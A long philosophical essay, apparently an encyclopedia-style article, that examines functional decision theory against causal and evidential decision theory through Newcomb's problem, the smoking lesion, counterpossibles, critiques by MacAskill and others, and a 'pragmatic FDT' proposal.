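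Suppose a scribe sits beside a calculator in Paris and writes down whatever it displays. Her note depends causally on the display. It also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

Finally, the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Anyone who knows that the colours match can infer one from the other. But if the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other in any sense. Yudkowsky and Soares think of the lesion and the cigarette in the same way.

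The definition does not fit all of these examples equally well. It is about two systems that compute one function, and a scribe who copies digits is hardly doing addition. When a ball breaks a window, the break depends causally on the throw, but it would be odd to say that the ball and the window compute the same thing. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares never give a strict definition for every case, and suggests one. On Barnett's version, B subjunctively depends on A if any of these conditions holds:

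- A and B are physical events, and B depends causally on A;
- A states what the agent's decision function outputs, and B follows logically from A;
- A states what the agent's decision function outputs, and B describes her act.

Subjunctive dependence includes every case of causal dependence, the relation CDT uses, along with some cases that aren't causal. Every subjunctive dependence also makes one thing evidence for another, which is the relation EDT uses, but one thing can be evidence for another without any subjunctive dependence between them.

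### Setting the output instead of the act

CDT values an act by setting the variable for the act and working out the effects. FDT uses the same operation on a different variable. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give formulas for both theories that come to this:

CDT value of *a* = Σ P(*s* | do(act = *a*)) × u(*a*, *s*)

FDT value of *a* = Σ P(*s* | do(output of the decision function = *a*)) × u(*a*, *s*)

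Soares and Levinstein's slogan for FDT is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The action is a physical event that happens once, in one body, but the output of the decision function is a mathematical fact, and the same output appears wherever something computes that function. An agent who follows FDT therefore imagines a change in every instance of her reasoning at once, including the one inside the predictor.

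Her graph for Newcomb's problem again has two chains with the same starting point:

output of the decision function → forecast → contents of box B → payoff

output of the decision function → act → payoff

A causal decision theorist's graph has the same shape, with the agent's disposition at the start, but she sets the act, which cuts it off from the forecast. A follower of FDT sets the first variable, the output of the decision function, and leaves every arrow after it in place. A causal decision theorist would get the same answer if she could set her own disposition, but by the time she chooses, her disposition at the moment of the examination is in the past. A follower of FDT can still set the function's output when she chooses, because that output isn't tied to a particular time.

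The agent's model has to include a variable for the output of the same procedure that is using the model. This is possible, though it looks circular, because the agent can have a name for the output without knowing what it is, and the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

FDT and CDT also differ in how they treat observations. In the ordinary problem, this difference has no effect because the agent sees nothing that tells her about box B. But suppose that box B is also transparent, and that the predictor fills it if it forecasts that she will leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. A follower of CDT or EDT who sees the million treats it as certain and takes both boxes. A follower of FDT sets a different variable, the output of her function *given a full box*. If that output is two-boxing, she would probably have faced an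 empty box. With a 99% accurate predictor, and assuming that she takes the $1,000 whenever box B is empty, one-boxing at the sight of a full box has a value of $990,010 and two-boxing has a value of $11,000. So she leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million, which many philosophers regard as a reason to reject FDT.

### Eve, Carl and Fiona

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theories by imagining three agents who follow them exactly. Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT. Each faces the standard Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and each has accurate beliefs about the situation.

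| | Eve | Carl | Fiona |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | conditions on the act | sets the act | sets the output of the decision function |
| **Probability of a full box if one-boxing** | 0.99 | *p* | 0.99 |
| **Probability of a full box if two-boxing** | 0.01 | *p* | 0.01 |
| **Value of one-boxing** | $990,000 | $1,000,000*p* | $990,000 |
| **Value of two-boxing** | $11,000 | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $11,000 |

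Eve repeats the expected-value argument for one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares give her expected value for one-boxing as $999,000, but 99% of $1,000,000 is $990,000, the figure they give for Fiona. The error does not affect her choice. If she is already certain that she will two-box, however, she gives one-boxing a probability of zero and cannot condition on it, so she two-boxes.

Carl assigns probability *p* to box B being full. He can see that he will two-box whatever *p* is and that the predictor will foresee this, so *p* should be about 0.01. He then expects $10,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, and usually gets $1,000.

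Fiona first sets the output of her decision function to one-boxing and follows the arrows in her graph. Her body takes one box, and the predictor, who has modelled the same function, has most likely forecast one-boxing and filled box B. Then she sets the output to two-boxing, and box B is most likely empty. She prefers the first result, so her decision function outputs one-boxing. Her figures are the same as Eve's, but she gets them by following the arrows, so she would have ignored a correlation that no arrow represented.

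Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fiona has no reason to change her mind at the last moment, because she never uses Carl's method. Once she has worked out that she one-boxes, she can be 99% sure that the million is in the box, and Carl's method would then give $990,000 for one-boxing and $991,000 for two-boxing. Fiona instead reasons that if she took both boxes, her function would have to output two-boxing, and the predictor would probably have forecast it. She still reasons this way after becoming confident that she one-boxes.

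Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about the dominance argument, which compares the two acts while keeping the contents of box B fixed. They think this is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Fiona uses a different dominance principle, under which one act dominates another if it does better when everything that depends on her function's output changes to match. Two-boxing is not dominant by that standard. But Carl can reject her standard as easily as she rejects his, so Yudkowsky and Soares accept that dominance cannot settle the dispute. They appeal instead to how much money each agent ends up with.

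### Why nothing travels back in time

Fiona can agree with Carl that the contents of box B were settled before she walked in, and she does not believe that her choice causes them. Her graph has no arrow from the act to the forecast, and no signal passes between them. Similarly, a student who works out 6288 + 1048 today does not change what a calculator displayed yesterday, but anyone who imagines the sum having a different answer must also imagine a different display. Because a mathematical fact has no place in time, Soares and Levinstein say that subjunctive dependence "is not time-sensitive", and that a predictor could have made the forecast before the agent was born.

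One objection is that Fiona acts as if she controlled a mathematical function, which nobody can do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Carl is no better off. If the world is deterministic, he can physically perform only one act, yet he chooses by imagining himself performing others. On their view, both agents compare imagined scenarios, and neither has to believe that more than one of them could really happen. This is a fair reply to the objection about control, but Fiona's theory still has a difficulty that Carl's does not. The scenarios Carl imagines are at least logically consistent, since the past could have been slightly different and led him to take one box. Fiona has to imagine a function giving a different output from the one it gives, which is logically impossible.

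### Why Fiona one-boxes and still smokes

Carl can use the same causal graph for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, but Fiona needs a different one for each. The forecast depends on her decision function, but the cancer doesn't, because a lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning. Her graph for the smoking lesion therefore has an arrow from the function's output to her act, but none to the lesion or the cancer. Setting the output to "smoke" or "refrain" doesn't change her probability of cancer, so she smokes.

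Part of the argument that the two problems differ does not rely on FDT. Before the predictor examines anyone, Carl would sign a binding promise to one-box, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill box B. He would not sign one to stop smoking, even before any cancer had spread, because it would not improve his chances. So if the agent can commit early, the two problems differ even on causal grounds. A two-boxer will agree, but add that the benefit of an early promise is no reason to leave $1,000 behind after the prediction has been made.

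In the smoking case, if the lesion works by making people like smoking, it changes their goals, and a person with different goals has a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give Fiona's graph two functions, one for each set of goals, and assume that she cannot tell which she is running. If *p* is her probability of having the lesion, smoking is worth *p* × $1,000 more to her than refraining. They also point out that Eve's beliefs cannot be accurate if everyone around her follows EDT as she does, because nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers stop using it.

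A blackmail case distinguishes FDT from EDT more clearly. An agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two situations: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. Suppose it arrives.

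Once Eve has the letter, paying is perfect evidence that the house is sound, so she pays. Fiona's graph has an arrow from her decision function to the letter but none to the termites. Her function's output determines whether she gets the letter when the house is sound (if she would pay) or when it has termites (if she would refuse). It doesn't change the chance of termites, so a policy of paying only adds a cost. If that chance is 10%, an agent who would pay loses $100,900 on average, and one who would refuse loses $100,000. Fiona refuses, and so does Carl. Eve cannot use the tickle defence here, because she pays even if she knows all her motives.

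### Supposing the impossible

A drawback of FDT is that it relies on counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible. A function's outputs are necessary. The sum of 6288 and 1048 could not have been anything but 7336, and if Fiona's decision function outputs one-boxing for her beliefs and goals, it could not have output two-boxing for them. Yet she has to suppose that it does in order to work out the value of two-boxing. FDT needs a counterpossible whenever there is a choice to make, because a function can output only one of the acts that the agent is comparing.

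The best-known theories of conditionals, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, make every counterpossible true, so Fiona cannot use them to choose between acts. On these theories, "if Fiona's function output two-boxing, box B would be empty" and "if Fiona's function output two-boxing, box B would be full" are both true.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. But they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical" and give some reasons for optimism. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. Fiona needs to know only how this predictor's forecast would differ if her function had a different output, which doesn't require a theory of all impossible suppositions. People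 already handle such questions tolerably well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

The comparison with mathematicians is only partly accurate. A mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false works out what follows and drops the supposition once it leads to a contradiction. Fiona, however, has to keep reasoning sensibly from "my function outputs two-boxing" even after she has proved that it doesn't.

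Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant, FDT′, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, rather than what would happen if her own function had a different output. She estimates how well she would do with each function on a list, then takes the action that the best one outputs. This seems to avoid impossible suppositions, because each function keeps its true outputs.

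They reject the variant because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, *d*. This function is the procedure of going through the list, and is not itself on the list. If the agent imagines only that she now runs some other function *f*, the forecast about *d* does not change, and she ends up reasoning like Carl. To make the forecast match, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* does so as if *d* behaved like *f*. That again requires her to suppose that *d* has outputs it does not have.

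### Would a world with false arithmetic contain any boxes?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) took the calculator example literally and tried to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he thought such a world would have radically different laws. Either the rest of mathematics would have to change along with the sum, or every mathematical statement would be true, since anything follows from a contradiction. In both cases he pictured a world without atoms or electrons, and therefore without anything of value. The same should hold for a world in which FDT has a different output from its actual one.

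If this is how to understand the supposition, FDT fails completely. Supposing that an agent's function has its actual output leaves the world as it is, while supposing any other output destroys it. Every agent would then conclude that its function's actual output is best, whether that is one-boxing or two-boxing.

Barnett reaches a similar result with a different argument. Suppose again that Fiona's function in fact outputs one-boxing. If she supposes that it outputs two-boxing, she assumes a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, including that two-boxing pays ten million dollars. The same reasoning could make FDT recommend any act. The argument depends on letting her draw every classical consequence of her supposition, which Barnett's definition of subjunctive dependence allows. Barnett grants that the theory's defenders might choose a more restrictive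 notion of consequence.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer with a rule from their 2017 paper. An agent who imagines a different output should change "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on it. Fiona's graph has arrows from her decision function to her act and to the forecast, but none to the laws of physics or to a prize of ten million dollars. She changes only what the arrows lead to, so she never considers the missing atoms or the ten million.

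The answer works within its limits, but it depends entirely on the graph. Fiona gets sensible results because someone has already decided what depends on her function, and FDT includes no rule for deciding this. MacAskill thought this made FDT less a new decision theory than a "promissory note". That seems too harsh when the predictor runs an exact simulation, since hardly anyone would disagree about the graph's arrows, but the charge is serious wherever people do disagree. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, replied beneath it that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories and that its vagueness was partly deliberate.

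### Is there now a method for finding the graph?

Kocurek, who says he follows CDT, makes the most developed attempt to supply what was missing in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). He argues that FDT seldom needs counterpossibles, because the phrase "the agent's decision function" is ambiguous in the same way as "the winning lottery number". If 4812 won, that number could not have been odd, but the winning number could have been odd, because a different number could have won. Similarly, the particular function the agent runs could not have had a different output, but "her decision function" could have, because she could have run a different function.

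Kocurek thinks this second reading still leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and to smoking in the lesion case. It also suits people, who do not know which function describes their decisions. The original difficulty remains for an agent who is certain which function she runs and would stay certain whatever its output. He suggests that such an agent might be someone who has had years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or an artificial agent with access to its own source code. FDT was developed with such artificial agents in mind from the start.

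The proposal is close to FDT′, and it avoids the objection to FDT′ only when the predictor's model comes from the agent. If she had run a different function all along, a predictor who examined her would have modelled that function, and the forecast would have differed for ordinary causal reasons. This doesn't hold for an alien machine on the far side of the universe that happens to compute the function she actually runs, because the machine would have computed that function even if she had run another. For the prisoner with a psychological twin, Barnett adds the assumption that whatever function one twin runs, the other runs too. The lottery-number reading therefore supports one-boxing against a predictor who has studied the agent, but it doesn't cover the cases in which subjunctive dependence was supposed to hold without any causal connection.

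For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek points to several theories on which not all counterpossibles are true. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by similarity to the actual world. Others extend causal graphs with variables for facts that could not have been otherwise, which is nearly what Fiona's graph requires. Kocurek's own view, developed with Ethan Jerzak, is that people who reason from an impossible supposition temporarily reinterpret their words.

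Kocurek uses this view to answer a worry about probability that he attributes to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. Suppose an agent assumes a contradiction, "A and not A". She should then give both A and "not A" a probability of 1, but the probabilities of a statement and its denial have to add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" has two meanings here. The agent may use the word in a deviant way while she entertains the contradiction, but the laws of probability apply to the word as the theorist uses it. Once we distinguish the two meanings, her probabilities obey the laws. This removes a formal obstacle, but it does not determine what probability she should give to a full box.

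To apply functional decision theory (FDT), an agent needs a graph of what subjunctively depends on her decision, but there has been little progress on how to construct one. Pearl developed methods for inferring causal arrows from observation and experiment. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no such method for subjunctive dependence and called this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. The same year, Soares and Levinstein acknowledged that there was no full theory of counterpossibles, or of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together. This acknowledgment remains in the version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* published in *The Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). Kocurek wrote in 2024 that there was still no counterpart to Pearl's methods.

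He does suggest that there may be no single correct graph for all purposes, in which case people could build graphs for particular applications, or artificial agents could learn which graphs earn them the most in typical situations. But an agent who adopts an arrow because agents with that arrow get rich cannot then cite it as an independent reason for thinking that the profitable act is rational. He also suggests that an agent could test a counterpossible by trying out reinterpretations that make the "if" part true and checking whether the rest is true as well. But only some reinterpretations are reasonable, and he doesn't explain how context determines which ones.

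Experiments are less useful for establishing subjunctive dependence than for establishing causes, because no experimenter can keep a function and its input the same, change the output, and observe the forecast. Teaching people a new argument before the predictor examines them, for instance, gives them a different decision function, so the result shows only whether the predictor's method responds to that change. Anyone applying FDT still has to judge whether the forecast depends on the function's output, using what they know about how the predictor works.

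## Does the forecast depend on the choice if the predictor does not run the agent's reasoning?

FDT is easiest to apply when the predictor simulates the agent, because the same reasoning then happens twice, once in her head and once in the simulation. But if the predictor only looks at her passport, her reasoning happens only once, and many forecasting methods are more like checking a passport than running a simulation.

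### Scots, the English and a green box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box, that the English tend to two-box, and that a predictor bases its forecast only on the agent's nationality. Another predictor might use the agent's past behaviour. A third might paint box A green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. None of these predictors runs the agent's decision function or anything like it, yet each can forecast better than chance. With the usual prizes, an accuracy just above 50.05% is enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

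MacAskill argues that when the predictor does not run the agent's reasoning, FDT has to treat the forecast as merely correlated with the choice and recommend two-boxing. Most ways of forecasting a choice involve no simulation, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for accepting the theory. Requiring the predictor to run only a similar function would not help, because a predictor who knows only the agent's nationality has no model of her reasoning.

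Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He is right about the expected-value argument, which uses only the predictor's accuracy. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the forecast would have been different if the agent's function had a different output, and this does not apply to a predictor who reads passports. Some people's intuitions also depend on the predictor's method. Neal, who does not argue from FDT, two-boxes when the forecast comes from data about groups and one-boxes when it comes from a conscious simulation.

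Nationality is also a poor example for MacAskill's purpose, because people usually know their own. A commenter on his essay pointed out that even EDT may recommend two-boxing to an Englishwoman who knows that the predictor leaves box B empty for the English. A gene she hasn't been tested for is a better example, because her choice is then still evidence about box B. EDT recommends one-boxing in that case, and FDT recommends two-boxing.

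Demski proposed distinguishing "evidential" Newcomb problems from "functional" ones. The untested gene creates an evidential problem but not a functional one. If box B is transparent and the predictor simulates the agent, the problem is functional but not evidential, because she can already see what the box contains. These labels match FDT's verdicts but don't explain why an agent should one-box in functional problems and two-box in the others. Vaniver, a commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argued that an agent should one-box only if the predictor uses features that she can control by deciding to one-box. She can't control her ancestry. A causal decision theorist will agree, but will add that she also can't control a simulation that finished yesterday.

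Demski also doubted that a forecast based on nationality is always wholly independent of the agent's function. Suppose that 10% of Scots, including the agent, read a certain fairy tale as children, and that the tale helps to explain why they two-box. If her function had output one-boxing, perhaps theirs would have too. This would matter if, for example, 45% of Scots one-box and the predictor follows the majority, because another ten percentage points would change the forecast from two-boxing to one-boxing. If only 30% one-box, the forecast would stay the same. The advice therefore depends on which other Scots would have reasoned differently if she had, and nobody has a method for working that out.

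### A small change in the predictor

MacAskill objects that FDT's recommendations change discontinuously. He imagines a physical process, S, that resembles the smoking lesion. S inclines some people to one-box and also causes money to appear in their box B. Nobody forecasts anything, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that a person inspects S and puts the million in box B if S is going to make the agent one-box. There is now a predictor, so FDT would presumably recommend one-boxing. MacAskill thinks it arbitrary that involving another person should change the recommendation, when that person might understand only part of what he is doing, or none of it. Alternatively, S could become more complicated by tiny steps until it amounted to a predictor. FDT's recommendation would change at some step, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that so small a physical change could determine whether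 an agent ought to one-box.

Vaniver denied that adding a person changes FDT's advice. S exists before the agent decides and does not depend on her function's output, so neither does the forecast of someone who merely reads S. FDT therefore recommends two-boxing with or without this person. This seems correct and answers the example with the inspector, but it does not answer the series in which S gradually turns into a model of the agent's reasoning.

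Demski and Vaniver both replied that sudden changes in the best act are normal. If the price of the more expensive of two hotels falls by imperceptible amounts, a traveller's choice between them will switch abruptly at some point. Demski noted that the same happens in CDT, where a slight change in the probabilities of two causal structures can reverse the recommendation.

This reply works only if the values change gradually. When the traveller switches, the two hotels are almost equally good. But suppose subjunctive dependence is all or nothing. Just before the critical step, FDT values one-boxing at $1,000 less than two-boxing. Just after it, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, FDT values one-boxing at $979,000 more. A tiny physical change then changes the difference in value by $980,000.

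FDT can avoid the jump if dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the amount by which a full box would be more probable if the function's output were one-boxing than if it were two-boxing. One-boxing is then better by

1,000,000*d* − 1,000 dollars,

which rises smoothly with *d* and passes zero at *d* = 0.001. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that a slightly inaccurate model weakens the connection between forecast and choice. They do not explain how to measure *d* for a process that is halfway to being a predictor, so the smooth version relies on a quantity that FDT cannot yet supply.

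### The calculator that reverses minus signs

MacAskill thinks that even a full simulation leaves FDT's advice unsettled. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not, so for 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the sign has its usual meaning, the device computes the negative of the sum, which is a different function. If people in that country write positive numbers with the sign, the device computes the ordinary sum in another notation. MacAskill holds that there is no further fact about which function it computes. He concludes that whether a simulation computes the agent's function is also a matter of interpretation, so FDT recommends one-boxing on one reading of the simulation's symbols and two-boxing on another.

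Another commenter on the essay replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a consistent translation turns one's results into the other's. Suppose a simulation of an English-speaking agent prints its output in French. The agent can compare taking one box while the simulation prints "une boîte" with taking two while it prints "deux boîtes", and she prefers the first.

This answers the calculator example well. The predictor has to connect the simulation's output to the money, and renaming the output does not alter that connection. Both displays also depend on the sum, however one reads the minus sign. Anyone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 should expect 7337 on the ordinary calculator and −7337 on the foreign one. The example shows that "computes the same function" is too narrow a condition for subjunctive dependence, so a definition should also cover functions related by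 a translation.

Allowing translations creates a different problem, because there may be far too many of them. MacAskill imagines that some process in the US economy is isomorphic to the agent's decision function. If the agent supposes a different output, she must also suppose a different economy, which could outweigh anything in the boxes. Demski agreed that a successful account must not have this consequence, and called it one of the main obstacles to finding one. The same problem arises with a coin on the table. An agent who faces Newcomb's problem once gives one of two outputs, and the coin shows one of two faces, so some translation always pairs the face showing with her act.

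The blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeated both the calculator and the economy objections in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). A commenter on the essay suggested that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation might solve the problem. On that account, a physical system carries out a computation only if it has separate parts whose states affect one another in the pattern the computation specifies, both for the actual input and for other possible inputs. A coin fails this test, and probably no part of the economy would pass it for a human decision. However, a test that compares internal steps may also exclude cases that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators had different designs, and a predictor might reach the agent's conclusion in fewer steps than she does.

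### Near copies

A realistic predictor would probably use a function that is only similar to the agent's. Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT then gives no verdict. Suppose the agent's function in fact outputs one-boxing. To apply FDT, we have to determine what the predictor's function would output if the agent's function output two-boxing instead. Both outputs are mathematical facts, and Bentham's Bulldog denies that there is any answer to how one such fact would change if another did. The same question arises for an almost exact copy of the agent, a brother, or two successive versions of an AI model.

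Using ordinary conditional probabilities does not solve the problem, because it brings back the verdicts that FDT was supposed to avoid. On this approach, the agent compares the money she would expect on learning that her function outputs one-boxing with the money she would expect on learning that it outputs two-boxing. If the predictor checks for a gene that is correlated with two-boxing, learning that her function outputs one-boxing is evidence that she lacks the gene, so on this approach she should one-box. By the same reasoning, she should give up smoking in the lesion case.

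The essay considers restricting the calculation to the outputs of other algorithms, since a lesion is not an algorithm. To show that this fails, it changes the lesion case so that an algorithm checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her smoking is evidence about that algorithm's output, so under the restricted theory she should again abstain. A follower of FDT will reply that the algorithm responds to the lesion, not to her decision function. That reply is probably right, but it relies on a prior judgement about what depends on her decision function, and the calculation was supposed to replace that judgement.

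Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT is "a collection of suggestions" and never gives a real recommendation. This goes too far, because the argument about similar functions does not apply to an exact simulation, though it is much stronger for near copies. Followers of FDT generally agree about the standard problems, but they know in advance which answers the theory is supposed to give, so their agreement is weak evidence that the theory determines those answers.

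Demski had earlier responded to MacAskill's version of this complaint by pointing out that CDT also takes its graph as given, and that a causal graph might even be harder to learn in some cases. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls both players than that they run on separate computers. But Demski conceded that ordinary methods of testing causes would find such a connection only by accident, because they were not designed to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

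### Two predictors that never disagree

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that FDT treats equivalent predictors differently. Suppose a gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, and box B holds $3,000 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. One predictor checks for the gene. The other simulates the agent with 99.9% accuracy and is wrong about exactly the people whose choices do not match their genes, so the two always make the same forecast. FDT seems to recommend two-boxing against the gene checker and one-boxing against the simulator.

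According to the essay, an agent's choice should not depend on which of two methods the predictor uses if both always give the same forecast. Suppose two predictors, one using each method, both send a signal, and whichever signal arrives first determines what goes into box B. The signals are always identical, so it seems absurd to care which one arrives first.

Whether this refutes FDT depends on why the predictors agree. A woman might have the gene but reason her way to one-boxing. By stipulation, the simulator wrongly forecasts that she will two-box. If it would forecast this however she reasoned, the so-called simulation depends on her gene and not her reasoning, and FDT recommends two-boxing against both predictors. If the predictors have only agreed in past cases, they could start to disagree as soon as people with the same genes learned a new argument. The two methods would then differ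 in whether the forecast depends on the agent's reasoning, which is the difference that matters under FDT.

Causal decision theorists need a similar distinction. A lamp wired to a switch and a lamp on a timer might have been on at exactly the same times all year, but only the wired lamp gives anyone a reason to use the switch. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that causal decision theory is probably correct, so the essay cannot rely on a general rule that perfectly correlated things deserve the same treatment. It has to justify applying such a rule to forecasts in particular, and the example of the two signals does so only for readers who already think the method of forecasting is irrelevant.

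### Pragmatic FDT

In mid-2026 a decision theorist proposed a version of FDT that does not define when two algorithms are the same and claims not to need counterpossibles. This version, pragmatic FDT, treats CDT as the default and departs from it only when the agent finds a useful match between her own decision process and some other process. It has four steps:

1. Find the act that CDT recommends and calculate its expected value. This is the baseline.
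2. Look for processes elsewhere in the world that probably match the agent's decision process under some translation.
3. For each match, find the decision rule that would do best if choosing it also set what the matching process does. Weight the result by the probability that the match is real, and use CDT's picture of the world for the remaining probability.
4. Adopt the best rule if its expected value is higher than the baseline. Otherwise, follow CDT.

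A match has a precise definition. Let *f* be the agent's decision function and *g* the function that describes the other process. Let φ be a reversible translation that pairs the inputs of *f* with those of *g*, and the outputs of *f* with those of *g*. The two match if

*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

for every input *x* that the translation covers. In the case of the foreign calculator, φ leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the result. The ordinary calculator gives 7336, φ turns this into −7336, and the foreign calculator displays −7336. The translation can ignore most details. A prisoner who faces her own copy only needs to know that they will both cooperate or both defect.

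The agent finds matches using the methods people already use to judge whether two programs do the same job. Identical code on two computers needs little checking. Two sorting programs may work differently inside and still produce the same lists. If she cannot see inside a device, she can try many inputs and look for one that gives a different result. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can run randomised trials to find out whether the forecasts depend on people's decisions or on something that merely accompanies them.

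The agent also has to be able to profit from the match. Nobody has found a usable translation between a person's decisions and the US economy, so a pragmatic agent ignores the possibility. This protects her from absurd advice in practice, but it does not explain why an accidental match with the economy would be irrelevant if she discovered one.

### How likely does a simulation have to be?

The weighting in step 3 gives a definite answer when the agent does not know how the predictor works. Suppose she gives a probability *p* to its running a perfect simulation of her. Otherwise the forecast is independent of her choice, and box B is full with probability *q*. The expected values are

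- one-boxing: 1,000,000*p* + 1,000,000(1 − *p*)*q*
- two-boxing: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*)*q*

The terms with *q* are the same, so one-boxing is better by 1,000,000*p* − 1,000 dollars. It pays as soon as *p* exceeds 0.001, or one chance in a thousand. If the simulation is right only 99% of the time, the threshold rises slightly, to about 0.00102. With *q* = 0.5 and a perfect simulation, the values are:

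| Probability *p* of a simulation | Expected value of one-boxing | Expected value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.01 | $505,000 | $496,000 |
| 0.1 | $550,000 | $451,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent has to calculate the baseline with the same weighting, which the four steps do not make clear. Suppose that *q* is 0.99 and *p* is 0.05. If she ignores the possible simulation in step 1, she values two-boxing at $991,000. Step 3 gives one-boxing a value of $990,500, so she sticks with two-boxing. But there is a 5% chance that a simulation of her has also two-boxed and left her with an empty box, which lowers the value of two-boxing to $941,500. Her mistake therefore costs her $49,000 on average.

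The low threshold weakens MacAskill's objection about nationality. Most forecasting methods may involve no simulation, but in the usual description of Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know which method the predictor uses. With the standard prizes, she should two-box only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the predictor is not simulating her. A follower of the original FDT who is unsure which graph is correct can make the same calculation.

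### From nationality to a full simulator

Pragmatic FDT recommends two-boxing against a predictor who uses only nationality, because the agent's decision cannot change her nationality. It also recommends two-boxing when the predictor checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. Someone would have to see genes change with people's decisions to establish a match in that case.

When the predictor is a shrewd human with a good instinct for people, the forecast is connected to the agent's decision process, but the predictor's instinct is limited. The agent would like to convey that she will one-box if the predictor is perceptive enough to see that she will, and two-box otherwise. This is hard to convey, so under the proposal she should usually two-box and expect the predictor to forecast that correctly. If the predictor fully simulates her, the forecast obviously matches her choice,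 and she should one-box. But if she is clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she should one-box if she is simulated and two-box if she is real, which gets her $1,001,000.

Under the proposal, the advice can flip more than once as the predictor or the agent improves, and each flip occurs because a match that the agent can use appears or disappears. The weighting also removes the sudden jump in value, as long as the probability of a match rises gradually along the series.

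With the usual prizes, though, the weighting does not support the advice about the shrewd human. If there is a 1% chance that his forecast matches the agent's choice, and it is otherwise independent of that choice, one-boxing earns her $9,000 more on average than two-boxing. Two-boxing makes more sense when box B holds less. In Bentham's Bulldog's version, box B holds at most $2,000, so one-boxing earns more on average only if that chance is above one half.

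### Does testing for a match avoid the counterpossible?

Pragmatic FDT offers sensible ways of looking for matches, but its central step is close to the original theory. In step 3, the agent imagines that choosing a decision rule also sets the output of a simulation that has already run, even for rules she will not choose. The original FDT has her suppose a different output for her function and change the forecast to fit, and step 3 has her do the same in different terms. Pragmatic FDT usefully limits what she may infer from this supposition, so that she never reaches a contradiction, but it does not explain why the simulation's output should change along with hers when its past causes stay fixed.

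Experiments alone cannot settle whether the forecast depends on the choice. If teaching people a new argument before the predictor examines them changes the forecasts, a causal decision theorist can accept that result and still two-box. The result supports one-boxing only if the agent may treat her present choice as determining both her act and the earlier forecast, which is the assumption in dispute.

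Near copies are difficult for a different reason. The weighting is designed for an agent who does not know whether a match exists, but she might know both programs in full and know that they are similar but not equivalent. Suppose they have given matching outputs on 97% of the problems anyone has tried. She could reasonably use 0.97 as the probability that they match on this one. But that estimate rests on a correlation between outputs, and the gene has an even higher correlation with two-boxing, 99.9%. To use the first figure and ignore the second, she needs to know already that the near copy's output depends on her decision function and that the gene does not.

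## Can the link between choice and forecast be handled without subjunctive dependence?

A follower of EDT can use both of those figures, 97% for the near copy and 99.9% for the gene, without asking what depends on her decision function. A follower of CDT can ignore both, because her choice causes neither the copy's output nor her genes. Neither theory needs subjunctive dependence, but EDT has trouble with what the agent knows about herself, and CDT has trouble with deterministic laws of nature.

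### Correlation and self-knowledge

In EDT, the link between choice and forecast is whatever correlation remains after the agent has taken account of everything she knows. This condition can reverse the theory's advice. Eells's tickle defence, which allows a follower of EDT to smoke in the lesion case, applies to the boxes as well if the predictor works from the beliefs and desires that produce the agent's choice. Once she knows what she believes and wants, her act gives her no further evidence:

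P(forecast | beliefs and desires, act) = P(forecast | beliefs and desires).

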